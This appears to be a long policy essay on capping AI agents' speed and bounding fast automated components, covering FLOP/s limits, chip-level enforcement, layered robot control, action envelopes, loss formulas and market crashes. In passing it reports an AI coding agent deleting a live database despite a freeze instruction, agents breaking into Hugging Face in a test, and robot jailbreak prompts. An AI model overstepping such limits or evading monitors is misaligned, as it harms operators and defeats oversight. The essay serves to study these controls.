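| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | The highest rate at which small systems could escape strict liability (responsibility for harm without proof of fault) | 10,000 | 50 million | 500,000 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | A ban on anything faster | 100,000 | 500 million | 5 million |

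These are upper bounds, because models also use operations to read prompts and keep track of long conversations. Real output would be lower still if a regulator counted the chips' capacity instead of the operations they performed. Erdil estimates that H100s generating text with Llama 3 70B, a medium-sized model, use only about 17% of their arithmetic capacity. At that rate, chips with a capacity of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would support about 850,000 copies of the larger model in the example.

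One copy running at 100 tokens per second uses 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a five-millionth of the limit. To hold it to a person's reading speed, the limit would have to be about 10¹² FLOP/s. That is a thousandth of what one H100 can do, and less than an ordinary gaming graphics card can.

Arithmetic rarely limits the speed of a single copy of a model. Erdil calculated how fast H100s could run each of five models, regardless of cost, and got maximum speeds of 106 to 215 tokens per second, using 14 to 460 chips per model. Moving weights out of memory and passing results between chips took up the time. The fastest of the five, DeepSeek-V3, would use only around a thousandth of its 14 chips' arithmetic capacity.

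Aguirre's limit therefore restricts how much thinking a group of copies can do together, but barely limits the speed of any one copy. It might still serve his purpose. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post, cites an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which would make the limit equal to 100,000 brains. Such estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest the cap would allow about as much thinking as a large organisation does. Aguirre also says chips could enforce a limit on a model's own running speed, but he doesn't propose a number.

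### Many slow copies in place of one fast one

If a law capped each copy at a tenth of its normal speed, a company could try to make up the loss with more copies. How well this works depends on how much of the task the copies can share out. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out the limit in 1967, and the formula now carries his name:

time with N copies = time with one copy × (share that must be done in order + divisible share ÷ N)

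For copies that run at a tenth of normal speed, Amdahl's law gives these results:

| Divisible share of the task | Slow copies needed to match one fast copy | Shortest possible time with unlimited slow copies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | Close to zero |
| 99% | 11 | 0.1 times the fast copy's time |
| 95% | 19 | 0.5 times |
| 90% | No number is enough | Just over 1 times |
| 50% | No number is enough | 5 times |
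| 0% | No number is enough | 10 times |

Searching 10,000 old emails for complaints about cracked kettles can be almost entirely divided up, so eleven slow copies would easily replace a fast one. Finding a fault in the shop's payment software is mostly sequential. The result of each test determines what to try next, so a hundred copies might all have to wait for the same test.

Experiments with language models show a similar split. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Agents that worked separately and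 pooled their answers also amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for teams whose coordinator checked the work.

This experiment measured the quality of results, not how long they took. Part of each team's loss came from splitting a fixed budget between its members. A cap on total FLOP/s would force the same kind of split. Under a cap on each copy's speed, a company could pay for more copies, so its losses would probably be smaller than those Kim and colleagues found. But extra agents don't always help. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026), which evaluated systems that organise their own teams, reports redundancy instead of the specialisation that theory predicts.

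Running copies in parallel can also save time on sequential tasks in a way that Amdahl's law doesn't account for. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, had several teams of LLM agents work on the same problem at once and stopped when one finished. Because some plans are shorter than others, this cut the time by a factor of up to 2.2 without reducing accuracy. A cap that slowed each copy tenfold might therefore slow such tasks only about fivefold.

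A cap on tokens per second per copy therefore works best against long sequential plans, such as the 200-step network break-in. It would do little to stop a criminal from sending a million fraudulent messages, since the work could be split among any number of slow copies. Limits on total computing or on actions would work better against that.

### Four means of enforcement

Most of the necessary hardware doesn't exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 mechanisms and found that the ones an international treaty would need most are the least mature.

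| Means | In use in 2026 | Still a design |
|---|---|---|
| Metered licences | Intel's paid unlocking of processor features; operation counters on the H100 | Tamper-resistant meters that slow or stop a chip when its licence runs out |
| Allow-listed connections | Fast links within fixed groups of chips | A list of permitted partner chips that the chip's owner cannot change |
| Hardware speed limits | Adjustable clock speeds | Throttles that software cannot switch off |
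| Reporting by data centres | Billing records, power meters and inspections | Technical proof that the reported figures are complete |

**Metered licences.** Every licensing scheme needs a licence, a meter and a way to slow the chip, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version that counts operations. Put together, the process would run as follows:

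1. A licensing body signs a digital licence with a secret key. The chip holds a matching public key in memory that nobody can alter, so it can reject forgeries.
2. The licence grants a budget of operations, and a meter on the chip subtracts from it as the chip works.
3. The operator requests a renewal before the budget runs out, and the licensing body decides whether to grant it.
4. Without a renewal, the chip stops or slows down. In one scheme that Ansari describes, it falls to 1% of its normal performance.

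A budget limits average speed but not peak speed. Suppose a chip gets a daily licence for a tenth of the operations it could perform in a day. At full speed, it could use up this budget in 2.4 hours, which is long enough for an agent to do a lot of damage. If the licence came in one-minute portions, the longest burst from a single portion would be six seconds. A speed cap would therefore require the licence to be renewed almost continuously, and a lost connection to the licensing body could stop legitimate work.

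The circuits could be small. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie that spreads 10,000 security blocks across a chip and uses less than 1% of an H100's transistors. The H100's existing counters would be cheaper to adapt, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat.

**Allow-listed connections** would limit the size of a cluster by giving each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to. But a list of 1,000 H100s, enough to reach Aguirre's reporting threshold, would allow more than twice as many chips as any of Erdil's five models needed to run at its top speed. The list would therefore limit a cluster's total work without slowing an individual copy of a model.

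Some proposals would allow slow links to chips outside the group, at less than one gigabyte per second. This limit might hinder the training of large models, which involves moving huge amounts of data, although Ansari notes that companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. The limit wouldn't stop agents from working together, because a copy writing 100 tokens per second produces about 400 bytes of text per second, and a link of one gigabyte per second could carry the messages of about 2.5 million such copies.

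**Hardware speed limits.** *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) presents controls that slow an AI chip's memory instead of its arithmetic. One control delays each request to the chip's L2 cache, a fast memory that all its cores share. At eight times the normal delay, a model wrote tokens 80% more slowly but read prompts at almost the same speed. Shrinking the same cache instead mainly slowed the reading of prompts. The controls slowed most other programs much less, and they took effect within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second.

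The added delay is the hardware proposal closest to a cap on serial speed. But Ma and colleagues tested it only in a simulation of an older Nvidia chip and intended it as an emergency response to suspicious behaviour, not as a permanent limit. A model that normally generates 80 tokens per second would still generate 16 with the delay, three times as fast as people read. The delay also reduces speed by a proportion, so a smaller or more efficient model on the same chip would run faster.

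They argue that better software couldn't recover much of the lost speed, because the programs they tested already adapt to the available hardware, but this may be too optimistic. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so each slow pass yields more text. Erdil estimates that this raises speed by 66% to 100% at the same cost. Only a company that wasn't already using the method could offset part of the slowdown this way.

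Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity they take. In 2023, a US executive order required reports on computing clusters that could exceed 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast internal networks. The government relied on companies' own figures, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the requirement never tested whether such reports would be accurate. Aguirre's proposed reporting threshold is 10¹⁸ operations per second, 100 times lower than the order's.

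Reports of this kind can show a cluster's size but not the speed of a single copy. Automatic classifiers have recognised AI training from power and network data with 95% accuracy, but Ansari found no systematic test of them against operators who tried to disguise training. Cloud providers' records also don't cover companies that own their chips, so a regulator would have to inspect those companies.

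### How quickly a cap would wear out

A limit in FLOP/s gets looser as models become more efficient. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If language models improved at that rate, in five years a system running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s could do what now takes 10²⁰. To keep the same practical effect, the ban would by then have to start where the reporting requirement starts today.

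Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to come into use. If efficiency kept improving at the rate seen in image recognition, a fixed limit would become roughly 150 to 1,500 times looser over those five and a half to eight years. That rate may not hold for language models, but even a much slower one would make a fixed number obsolete. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit, and he accepts that regulating the amount of computation might eventually stop being useful.

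Falling chip prices would also give a regulator far more owners to track. The same study found that the cost of a given computing performance fell about 30% a year. Aguirre estimated that enough B200 chips to reach his reporting threshold cost about $5 million in 2025. At that rate of decline, they would cost $500,000 six and a half years later.

A cap on tokens per second per copy would lose its effect more slowly in one respect, because faster chips wouldn't raise the limit. Better models would still achieve more with each token, but people would have as long as before to read what the model wrote, provided that it still reasoned in readable text.

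### What speed is worth

Customers pay a lot for speed. When Anthropic introduced fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, it charged up to six times the standard rate for 2.5 times the speed, or $150 instead of $25 per million output tokens on shorter requests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. For anyone who paid this, a token's value rose at least roughly with the square of its speed. Erdil found that 2024 prices across the industry fitted a steeper relationship, with value rising as the cube of speed. On that relationship, a cap that halved the speed would cut a token's value to an eighth. His model treats all customers as alike, so the exponent is only a rough guide. Slower service is also cheaper to provide.

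The price of speed has since fallen. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for fast mode on Claude Opus 5 and $40 on Opus 5.5, although its more expensive model, Claude Fable 5.2, costs $80. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging, rapid changes to code and tight deadlines, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks. A cap would give overseers the most extra time on long autonomous tasks, and customers seem to value speed less there than when a person is waiting for each answer. A cap on unattended agents would therefore probably sacrifice much less value than a cap on every use.

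### Why a company or state would be tempted to exceed a cap

A company that obeyed a cap while its rivals ignored it would lose its most impatient customers, and the rivals' fast agents would be as dangerous as before. If the rivals obeyed, a company that broke the cap would have the only fast product on the market. Companies would therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by exceeding the cap whatever its rivals do, even if every company would prefer that all of them obeyed.

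Penalties can deter companies from breaking the cap if the chance of being caught is high enough. If breaking the cap earns a company £5 million and inspectors would catch it one time in five, the fine would have to exceed £25 million to make cheating unprofitable. Detection is nearly certain for a service on public sale, because any customer can time the output. Internal use is much harder to detect, and a faster model could be especially valuable there, for example in the company's own research. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so a cap that covered only commercial services would not have applied to them.

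A state that acted alone would face the same temptation, and companies could easily move the work abroad. A signal to a distant data centre and back takes perhaps a tenth of a second, which a customer waiting 12 seconds for a reply wouldn't notice. Aguirre argues that companies can generally avoid a local ban by relocating, so at least the United States and China would have to decide independently to accept limits and then agree on how to verify them.

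Control over the chips could make an agreement enforceable, since one company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced ones, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of them. But Ansari expects many states to reject chips that a foreign authority can switch off. Aguirre suggests dividing that power, so that a licence would need signatures from, say, three of five governments. No single government could then shut down another's data centres, but any three could, so a country that expected to be outvoted would have good reason to build its own chips.

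## How fast the narrow components can run

A cap on the general component's speed doesn't determine how fast the parts that act may run. The kettle shop's payment program might pay one refund a second or a thousand, and nobody can check a thousand refunds a second. A narrow component can still run faster than anyone can follow if it can do only a tolerable amount of harm before something stops it. People already leave very fast machines unattended. A car's anti-lock brakes, for example, adjust their pressure several times a second without the driver approving each adjustment.

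### A slow layer over a fast one

In layered control, a slow layer sets goals and bounds, and a fast layer works out from moment to moment how to meet the goals within the bounds. In a heating system, the slow layer is the person who sets the thermostat to 20 degrees, and the fast layer is the thermostat, which switches the boiler on and off all day.

Robots that follow spoken instructions need layers of models because large models are too slow to control a moving arm and small ones can't interpret language well enough. *Helix*, a model that the American robot maker Figure introduced in 2025, has two layers. "System 2", a vision-language model with 7 billion weights, interprets the camera images and the instruction, and updates its guidance 7 to 9 times a second. "System 1", with 80 million weights, turns this guidance into movements of the arms, hands, torso and head 200 times a second.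 It also receives the camera images, so if a cup starts to slip, it can adjust the grip about 25 times before the next guidance arrives.

The 2026 version, described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, adds a third layer, "System 0", for the whole body. It has only 10 million weights and sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second to keep the robot balanced.

In Google's *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a large model in a data centre responds within 160 milliseconds, and a small decoder on the robot produces the movements. The robot takes about 250 milliseconds to act on what it sees. Movements arrive several at a time, so the robot still gets 50 commands a second, or about 12 during that delay.

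Other designs use quite different rates. *CLIFT* (2026) equipped a humanoid robot with a version of Google's model that runs without the cloud. The model planned 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and planned again only after the robot had carried it out, while a separate controller kept the robot upright. In *NebulaVLA* (2026), the planner runs at about half the speed of the controller.

| System | Slow layer | Fast layers |
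|---|---|---|
| Helix (2025) | 7–9 updates a second | 200 commands a second |
| Helix 02 (2026) | No rate given | 200 and 1,000 a second |
| Gemini Robotics (2025) | About 250 ms from image to movements | 50 a second |
| Google's on-device model in *CLIFT* (2026) | One plan every 1.6 seconds | Separate balance controller, no rate given |
| *NebulaVLA* (2026) | About 10 a second | About 20 a second |

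Google's newer models keep the division between planning and generating movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a version in July 2026 that controls the whole body. Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that one model plans from instructions and video while another generates the movements, and that the system responds with a delay because it runs on cloud servers.

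A delay means the fast layer works from old guidance. As *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) explains, guidance from the cloud describes the scene as it was when the camera took the picture. The robot can wait for newer guidance, which makes it less responsive, or continue with the guidance it has. A robot walking at one metre per second covers 25 centimetres in 250 milliseconds and 1.6 metres in 1.6 seconds.

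So a cap on the general component would leave more for the narrow ones to handle. If a regulator limited System 2 to one update a second, the robot probably wouldn't fall over, since other layers keep it balanced and the robot in *CLIFT* managed with less frequent plans. But if somebody moved a cup, the robot might reach for its old position. A person still couldn't approve every update at that rate. She controls the robot at a higher level, through tasks such as "Carry the bowls to the counter" and whatever limits the robot's makers have built in.

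One defence of selective caps, that people could read the instructions a slow planner sends to fast components, doesn't hold for Helix. Its planner, System 2, passes System 1 a list of numbers whose meaning emerged when Figure trained the two together. A planner that calls other programs as tools, like the one described in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), should be easier to inspect because ordinary software can log each request.

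### A simple controller that takes over

Bounds need something to enforce them. Engineers call one family of methods run-time assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well but is too complicated to verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge. It works like this:

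1. Engineers work out the conditions from which the simple controller can always bring the system back to safety.
2. The complex controller runs the system while the monitor checks where it is heading.
3. If the next step could take the system outside those conditions, the monitor hands control to the simple controller.
4. Once the system is safe again, the complex controller may resume.

Sha (2001) gave the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, and its backup used the control laws of the older 747.

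A narrow component can also take over from a human controller. Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried a system that predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. If the pilot has almost no time left to avoid hitting the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and gives control back. It has saved more than ten pilots, several of whom had passed out.

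The monitor has to act early enough for the simple controller to succeed, and this limits the speed of the complex one. For a warehouse robot heading towards a shelf, the simple controller might do nothing except brake:

distance needed = speed × switching delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

If switching takes a tenth of a second and the robot slows by 2 metres per second every second, the monitor must take control at least 1.2 metres from the shelf when the robot is moving at 2 metres per second. At 4 metres per second, it needs 4.4 metres, so the robot can't safely go that fast in an aisle with only 3 metres of clear space, however capable its main controller is.

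This design is attractive for AI because engineers have to verify only the monitor and the simple controller, not the neural network. But they have to define the danger in terms that the monitor can measure. It can measure the distance to a shelf, but it can't determine whether a customer deserves a refund or whether the liquid in a cup is bleach.

Google DeepMind (2026) recommends in a model card that developers connect its motor model to one of its reasoning models to guard against dangers that depend on meaning. The reasoning model is itself a general model, so it can't offer the guarantee that a verified controller does. Google has also published 1,500 prompts designed to get a robot to do something dangerous. UA.News reports that the company's newest system responded safely to 98.8% of such attempts, and an earlier reasoning model to 73.5%. Even at the better rate, about 18 of the 1,500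 prompts would succeed, and an attacker can make repeated attempts.

### The action envelope

Many cybersecurity decisions, such as whether to cut off a computer that is leaking data, can't wait for a person. Requiring approval for each would make the defence useless, and staff would soon remove the requirement. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes that people make the decision earlier. An accountable person sets an action envelope, a class of actions the machine may take at full speed and the bounds on them. The defining condition is that the organisation can reverse any action inside the envelope on a timescale it can tolerate.

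The machine takes actions within the envelope without prior approval, and people audit a sample afterwards. Actions outside it need approval first. If such an action can't wait for approval, the machine isn't given the ability to take it.

A shop's envelope might cover refunds of up to $50, once per order, to the card used for the purchase, with each refund held for an hour before it becomes final. A $60 refund would go to a clerk, as would a $40 refund to a different card.

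Ghanem decides how much freedom an action should get by asking how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone can undo it, whether there is time for review, whether an independent check exists and whether an attacker could manipulate the inputs. He considers reversibility the most important of these. Similar-looking actions can get very different answers:

| Action | Most freedom allowed | Reason or condition |
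|---|---|---|
| Sort and rank security alerts | Runs by itself | Changes nothing on the network |
| Block a suspicious source of traffic | Runs inside an envelope | The block expires automatically |
| Disconnect a live server | Runs inside an envelope | Staff have tested automatic restoration; otherwise a person approves |
| Try an attack on a copy of a system | Runs inside an envelope | The copy has no route to the internet |
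| Try the same attack on the live system | A person approves each target | It could cause real damage |
| Change the envelope | A person decides | Otherwise the machine could set its own limits |

Ghanem's condition on reversibility is not quite consistent. His definition requires everything in the envelope to be reversible, but his rule for assigning freedom also allows irreversible actions if a reliable independent check exists and there is no time for review. Airbags need that exception, and engineers can test them thoroughly enough to justify it. The exception would be risky for a language model checked by another language model.

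When reviewers can't keep up, Ghanem would widen the envelope rather than let them skim, and would record who made that decision. He predicts that once the volume is high, auditing a sample of bounded actions catches more errors than approving every action. He presents this as a hypothesis for others to test, but testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands, which is some evidence for it.

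### A bound on the loss

An envelope limits each action, but a fast machine can take a great many of them before anyone intervenes. In the worst case, every action from the start of a fault is wrong:

loss before the stop = actions per second × seconds until the stop × harm per action

If this must not exceed what the organisation can tolerate, the highest safe rate follows:

highest safe rate = tolerable loss ÷ (harm per action × time to stop)

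Suppose a shop pays refunds of at most $50 each and could survive losing $30,000. If a person needs ten minutes (600 seconds) to stop the payment program, the highest safe rate is $30,000 ÷ ($50 × 600), or one refund a second. If an automatic stop works within one second, the highest safe rate is 600 refunds a second.

The time to stop runs from the first wrong action, while the response time in earlier examples ran from the first visible sign. The difference matters when errors stay hidden:

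| Time from first wrong refund to stop | Highest safe rate |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 600 a second |
| 1 minute | 10 a second |
| 10 minutes | 1 a second |
| 1 week | 86 a day |

The last row is too strict for most hidden errors, because someone would very likely notice within a week if the program got every refund wrong. If only one refund in a hundred is wrong, the shop can pay a hundred times as many, or about 8,600 a day. Being able to undo actions also raises the limit. If the shop can recover 90% of the money it pays out by mistake, the harm per refund falls to $5, and a shop that can stop the program within ten minutes can allow ten refunds a second.

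An automatic stop raises the safe rate only for the faults it detects. A rule that halts payments when one customer gets two refunds won't be triggered if 10,000 customers each get one refund they aren't owed. If the program is making 600 payments a second when such a fault appears, it will make 360,000 payments worth $18 million in the ten minutes a person needs to stop it. The shop should therefore calculate a safe rate for each kind of fault and use the lowest, unless it can rule out the faults that require the lower rates.

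A spending allowance avoids this problem. The shop could let the program pay 600 refunds and then stop until somebody renews the allowance. The worst loss is $30,000 whether the program takes a second or an hour, and the program stops even if no fault has been recognised. This suits a product recall, when 400 customers need their money at once. But the average rate still depends on how fast people can check the refunds. If a person takes ten minutes to check each batch of 600, the program averages only one refund a second.

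### Where the formula breaks

Suppose that a program can also delete the shop's order records, and that losing them would cost $1 million. With a ten-minute stop, the formula gives a safe rate of one deletion every 5.6 hours. The number is meaningless, because the first deletion already costs 33 times the tolerable loss. The formula needs a second condition:

harm per action ≤ tolerable loss

When an action fails this condition, slowing the program down doesn't help. Either a person must approve the action beforehand or the program must be unable to take it. A tested backup can reduce the million-dollar loss to a few hours' work, and the formula then applies again. Ghanem describes how, in 2025, an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database even though it had been told not to change anything during a freeze. The company got its data back only because the platform had kept a snapshot.

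Some harm keeps growing after the machine stops. If a program publishes a customer's password, halting the program doesn't stop people who have already copied the password from using it. Other harm is unacceptable in any amount. A hospital can't decide how fast its pumps may run by setting a tolerable number of fatal doses.

The failure depends on whether the harm from one action is small and stays small, not on irreversibility alone. Even if the shop can never recover a $50 refund, it can absorb 600 of them. For machines that move, asking about the size of the harm is often more useful than asking whether an action can be undone. Ghanem acknowledges that reversal is often impossible in physical systems and that his framework would need a separate treatment of them. Safety standards for robots that work beside people limit how hard a robot may press or strike, so that contact doesn't injure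 anyone even though it can't be undone.

### What makes a fast module safe to leave alone

The bound assumes that a component takes only the actions on its list and that somebody can stop it. A component that meets four conditions makes this a reasonable assumption:

- It can take only a bounded set of actions. The payment program can pay up to $50 to a card on file and do nothing else.
- It does not replan. If the bank rejects a payment, the program reports an error. A general agent in its place might look for another way to get the money to the customer.
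- Its makers have tested its behaviour across the conditions it will meet.
- It has a safe stopping state. A payment program can stop between two payments, but a humanoid robot that loses power on the stairs will fall, so it needs a controller that can bring it to rest.

Testing should produce a number for how often a component fails. In *Engineering the future*, a later chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that autonomous systems need guarantees on the scope of their actions. He defines a guarantee as a probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe it. By a standard statistical rule, if a component passes *n* independent tests without failing, its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence. Three million tests without a failure would therefore support a claim of less than one failure in a million.

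High speed makes testing much easier for narrow components. At 600 refunds a second, three million simulated refunds take 83 minutes. Figure trained System 0 in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. Test results hold only if the tests resemble real use. Google DeepMind evaluated its on-device robot model mainly on stationary two-armed robots, and the model card does not cover the risks of mobile robots. Anyone who put the model on a walking robot would have to start testing again.

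The same trend in robotics makes components harder to check by reading them. System 0, a neural network, replaced 109,504 lines of code handwritten by Figure's engineers. The company says it balances the robot better, but nobody can find its faults by reading it, so all of the assurance has to come from tests and an outside monitor.

### How fast modules fail

Envelopes need limits on totals as well as on single actions. A limit of $50 per refund does not prevent ten refunds of $50 to the same customer. A language model might issue them to help someone with a $500 claim, and a thief might exploit the same gap. An attacker can also turn a correctly enforced envelope against its owner. If a defence program blocks any source of suspicious traffic, someone could forge traffic that appears to come from the company's bank. Every step would be within the envelope, but the automatic expiry that Ghanem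 recommends would limit the damage.

An instruction alone does not keep an agent within its limits. The agent that deleted the database had been told to leave it alone but was still able to delete it. Afterwards, the platform's owner made the separation of test and live data automatic and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

**Safe modules can interact badly.** In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were offering a textbook about flies for millions of dollars. Each day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Either rule is harmless against an ordinary competitor, but together they raised both prices by 27% a day, and the more expensive copy reached $23.7 million before someone intervened.

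Starting from $100, the price takes 52 rounds to get that high. At one round a day, the sellers had over seven weeks to notice, but at one a second they would have had less than a minute. Testing each program separately would have found nothing wrong, but a maximum price in either one would have ended the spiral at any speed. Similar loops have contributed to crashes in financial markets.

A component and its monitor can fail together as well. If a component makes an error in 1% of jobs and its monitor misses 10% of errors, only 0.1% of jobs should end in an undetected error. This assumes that the two are independent. Ghanem writes the general case as:

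undetected errors = error rate × miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the monitor tends to miss the same errors that the component tends to make. Two copies of one language model are likely to share blind spots. If the monitor misses half of the component's errors instead of a tenth, undetected errors rise fivefold, to 0.5% of jobs. Buying the monitor from another company may not solve this, because developers train their models on much of the same text. Ghanem cites an experiment in which a majority vote among programs from five models improved reliability less than half as much as independent errors would have allowed. A simple counter that stops payments at 600 has no such overlap with the model it monitors, but it catches only one kind of problem.

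**The narrow module is really a general one.** Suppose the shop replaces its fraud filter with a language model to interpret customers' messages better. The model still returns a score between 0 and 1, so its actions remain bounded, but a customer can now write a message that gets it to return a 0. If the shop later lets it look up accounts and email customers for evidence, it can plan and has become a second agent, even if everyone still calls it the fraud filter.

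A legal speed cap that slowed general components and exempted narrow ones would encourage this, because a company would gain by describing its language model as a customer-service module. An inspector would have to ignore the label and test how the component behaves when someone tries to misuse it. Ghanem says only an accountable person may decide to replace a model. That rule would apply to the shop's first change, but the second might look like a minor settings change.

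### Designs made entirely of bounded parts

Some researchers have proposed building very capable AI without a powerful general component. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could take the form of Comprehensive AI Services. Each service would do a bounded task with bounded resources and time. Together, the services could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including developing new services, but no single service would pursue long-term goals.

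For example, if people wanted a better kettle, one service might analyse complaints, another might propose handles and a third might test them in simulation. People would choose the design and decide whether to make it. Each service could run as fast as its developers liked, because it would stop after delivering its result.

The strongest criticism is that agents may work better. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), before Drexler's report appeared, that a system that chooses its own actions can learn more efficiently, and that users will prefer it to one that waits for them. Helix supports a related point about training, since Figure trained its two layers together and had them communicate in numbers, giving up a readable boundary between them for better performance.

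Drexler's forecast has also proved only partly right. Since 2019, much of AI's generality has come from single large models rather than from collections of specialised services, though companies do connect these models to narrow tools. Drexler adapted his idea in 2023. In his open agency model, some language models propose plans, others criticise them, and people decide which plan to follow. This keeps the roles bounded even though the models that fill them are general. It also puts people back on the critical path, which slows the whole system down.

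Aguirre's *Engineering the future* makes a similar proposal for composite systems, in which some parts may be black boxes but none comes close to human-level general intelligence. Only the whole would be both highly general and highly capable. The booksellers' programs show that limits on each part don't automatically limit the whole, so the connections between the parts need limits too.

Conjecture, a London AI company, suggested a different kind of limit in February 2023. Its Cognitive Emulation proposal called for systems that reach conclusions the way a person would and use as little opaque neural network computation as possible. Developers would keep track of every part they didn't understand. The system would stay within the range of human abilities, so that laws, management and the other ways people control each other would work on it.

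Critics complained that Conjecture gave too little technical detail for anyone to judge whether this was possible. Some doubted that human reasoning is any more transparent. A good chess player can't fully explain why a move looks right, so a faithful copy of her thinking would be about as hard to explain. Others thought the work would take ten years or more, and that ordinary methods would produce dangerous systems sooner. Splitting a system into parts doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand how the parts behave together, an objection that also applies to Drexler's services.

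The criticism most relevant to speed is that a system with human abilities is comparable to a human only if it runs at a human pace. A thousand copies that each think a thousand times as fast as a human would do a million hours of thinking every hour, and we could not use our experience with human employees to manage them. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, accepted in an interview that someone could make such a system superhuman just by changing its settings, and that it would then no longer be safe. A design that relies on human-level reasoning would therefore also need a speed cap.

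## Tests from financial markets and weapons

For decades, financial exchanges and air-defence systems have used narrow-purpose machines that act faster than people can follow, within limits that people set beforehand. Investigators have reconstructed several of their accidents in detail, so we can compare when the machine acted, when somebody noticed and when somebody stopped it.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

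US share prices plunged and recovered within about 20 minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The main account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and its counterpart for futures.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. An earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

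High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then repeatedly resold them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few new buyers had appeared.

| Time | What the machines did | What people did |
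|---|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program began selling | Chose a program that ignored price |
| 2:41–2:45:27 | E-mini prices fell more than 5% | |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds | |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed and prices steadied | |
| About 2:47 | The Dow Jones share index reached its low, and many firms' programs had stopped trading | Traders checked their data and risks before resuming |
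| 3:00 | Most shares were back near their earlier prices | |
| After the close | | Exchanges agreed which trades to cancel |
| 18 May | | Regulators published preliminary findings |
| 30 September | | Regulators published their final report |

A fall of 12.75 points in about half a second set off the five-second pause, according to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange. Nobody could have understood the situation in five seconds, but trading programs had time to place new buy orders. Prices began to rise as soon as trading resumed, although one case can't prove that the pause ended the fall.

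The stock market's emergency halt was not triggered on May 6, 2010. Schapiro (2010), in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, her Senate testimony as SEC chairman, put the Dow's fall at 9.16%, below the first threshold of 10%. After 2:30 p.m., even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading.

That evening, before anyone knew the cause, the exchanges cancelled trades in 326 securities that had been made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. Two weeks later, Schapiro could offer only working hypotheses, and experts still disagree. CME Group objected that the fund accounted for less than 9% of E-mini volume while its program ran. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had placed large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty, but many commentators doubt that one small trader could have moved the market so much.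 The exchanges could undo the worst trades without understanding what caused them, but people can rarely undo the damage once an AI agent has leaked a file or attacked a server.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost over $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

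Knight had installed new code on this system, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function called Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight moved that counter in 2005 and never retested the function, so on the eighth server it did not stop sending orders.

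| Time | What the software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| From 8:01 a.m. | Sent 97 e-mails that named a Power Peg error | Nobody acted on them |
| 9:30 | Began trading without limit as the market opened | Senior staff saw large positions building up |
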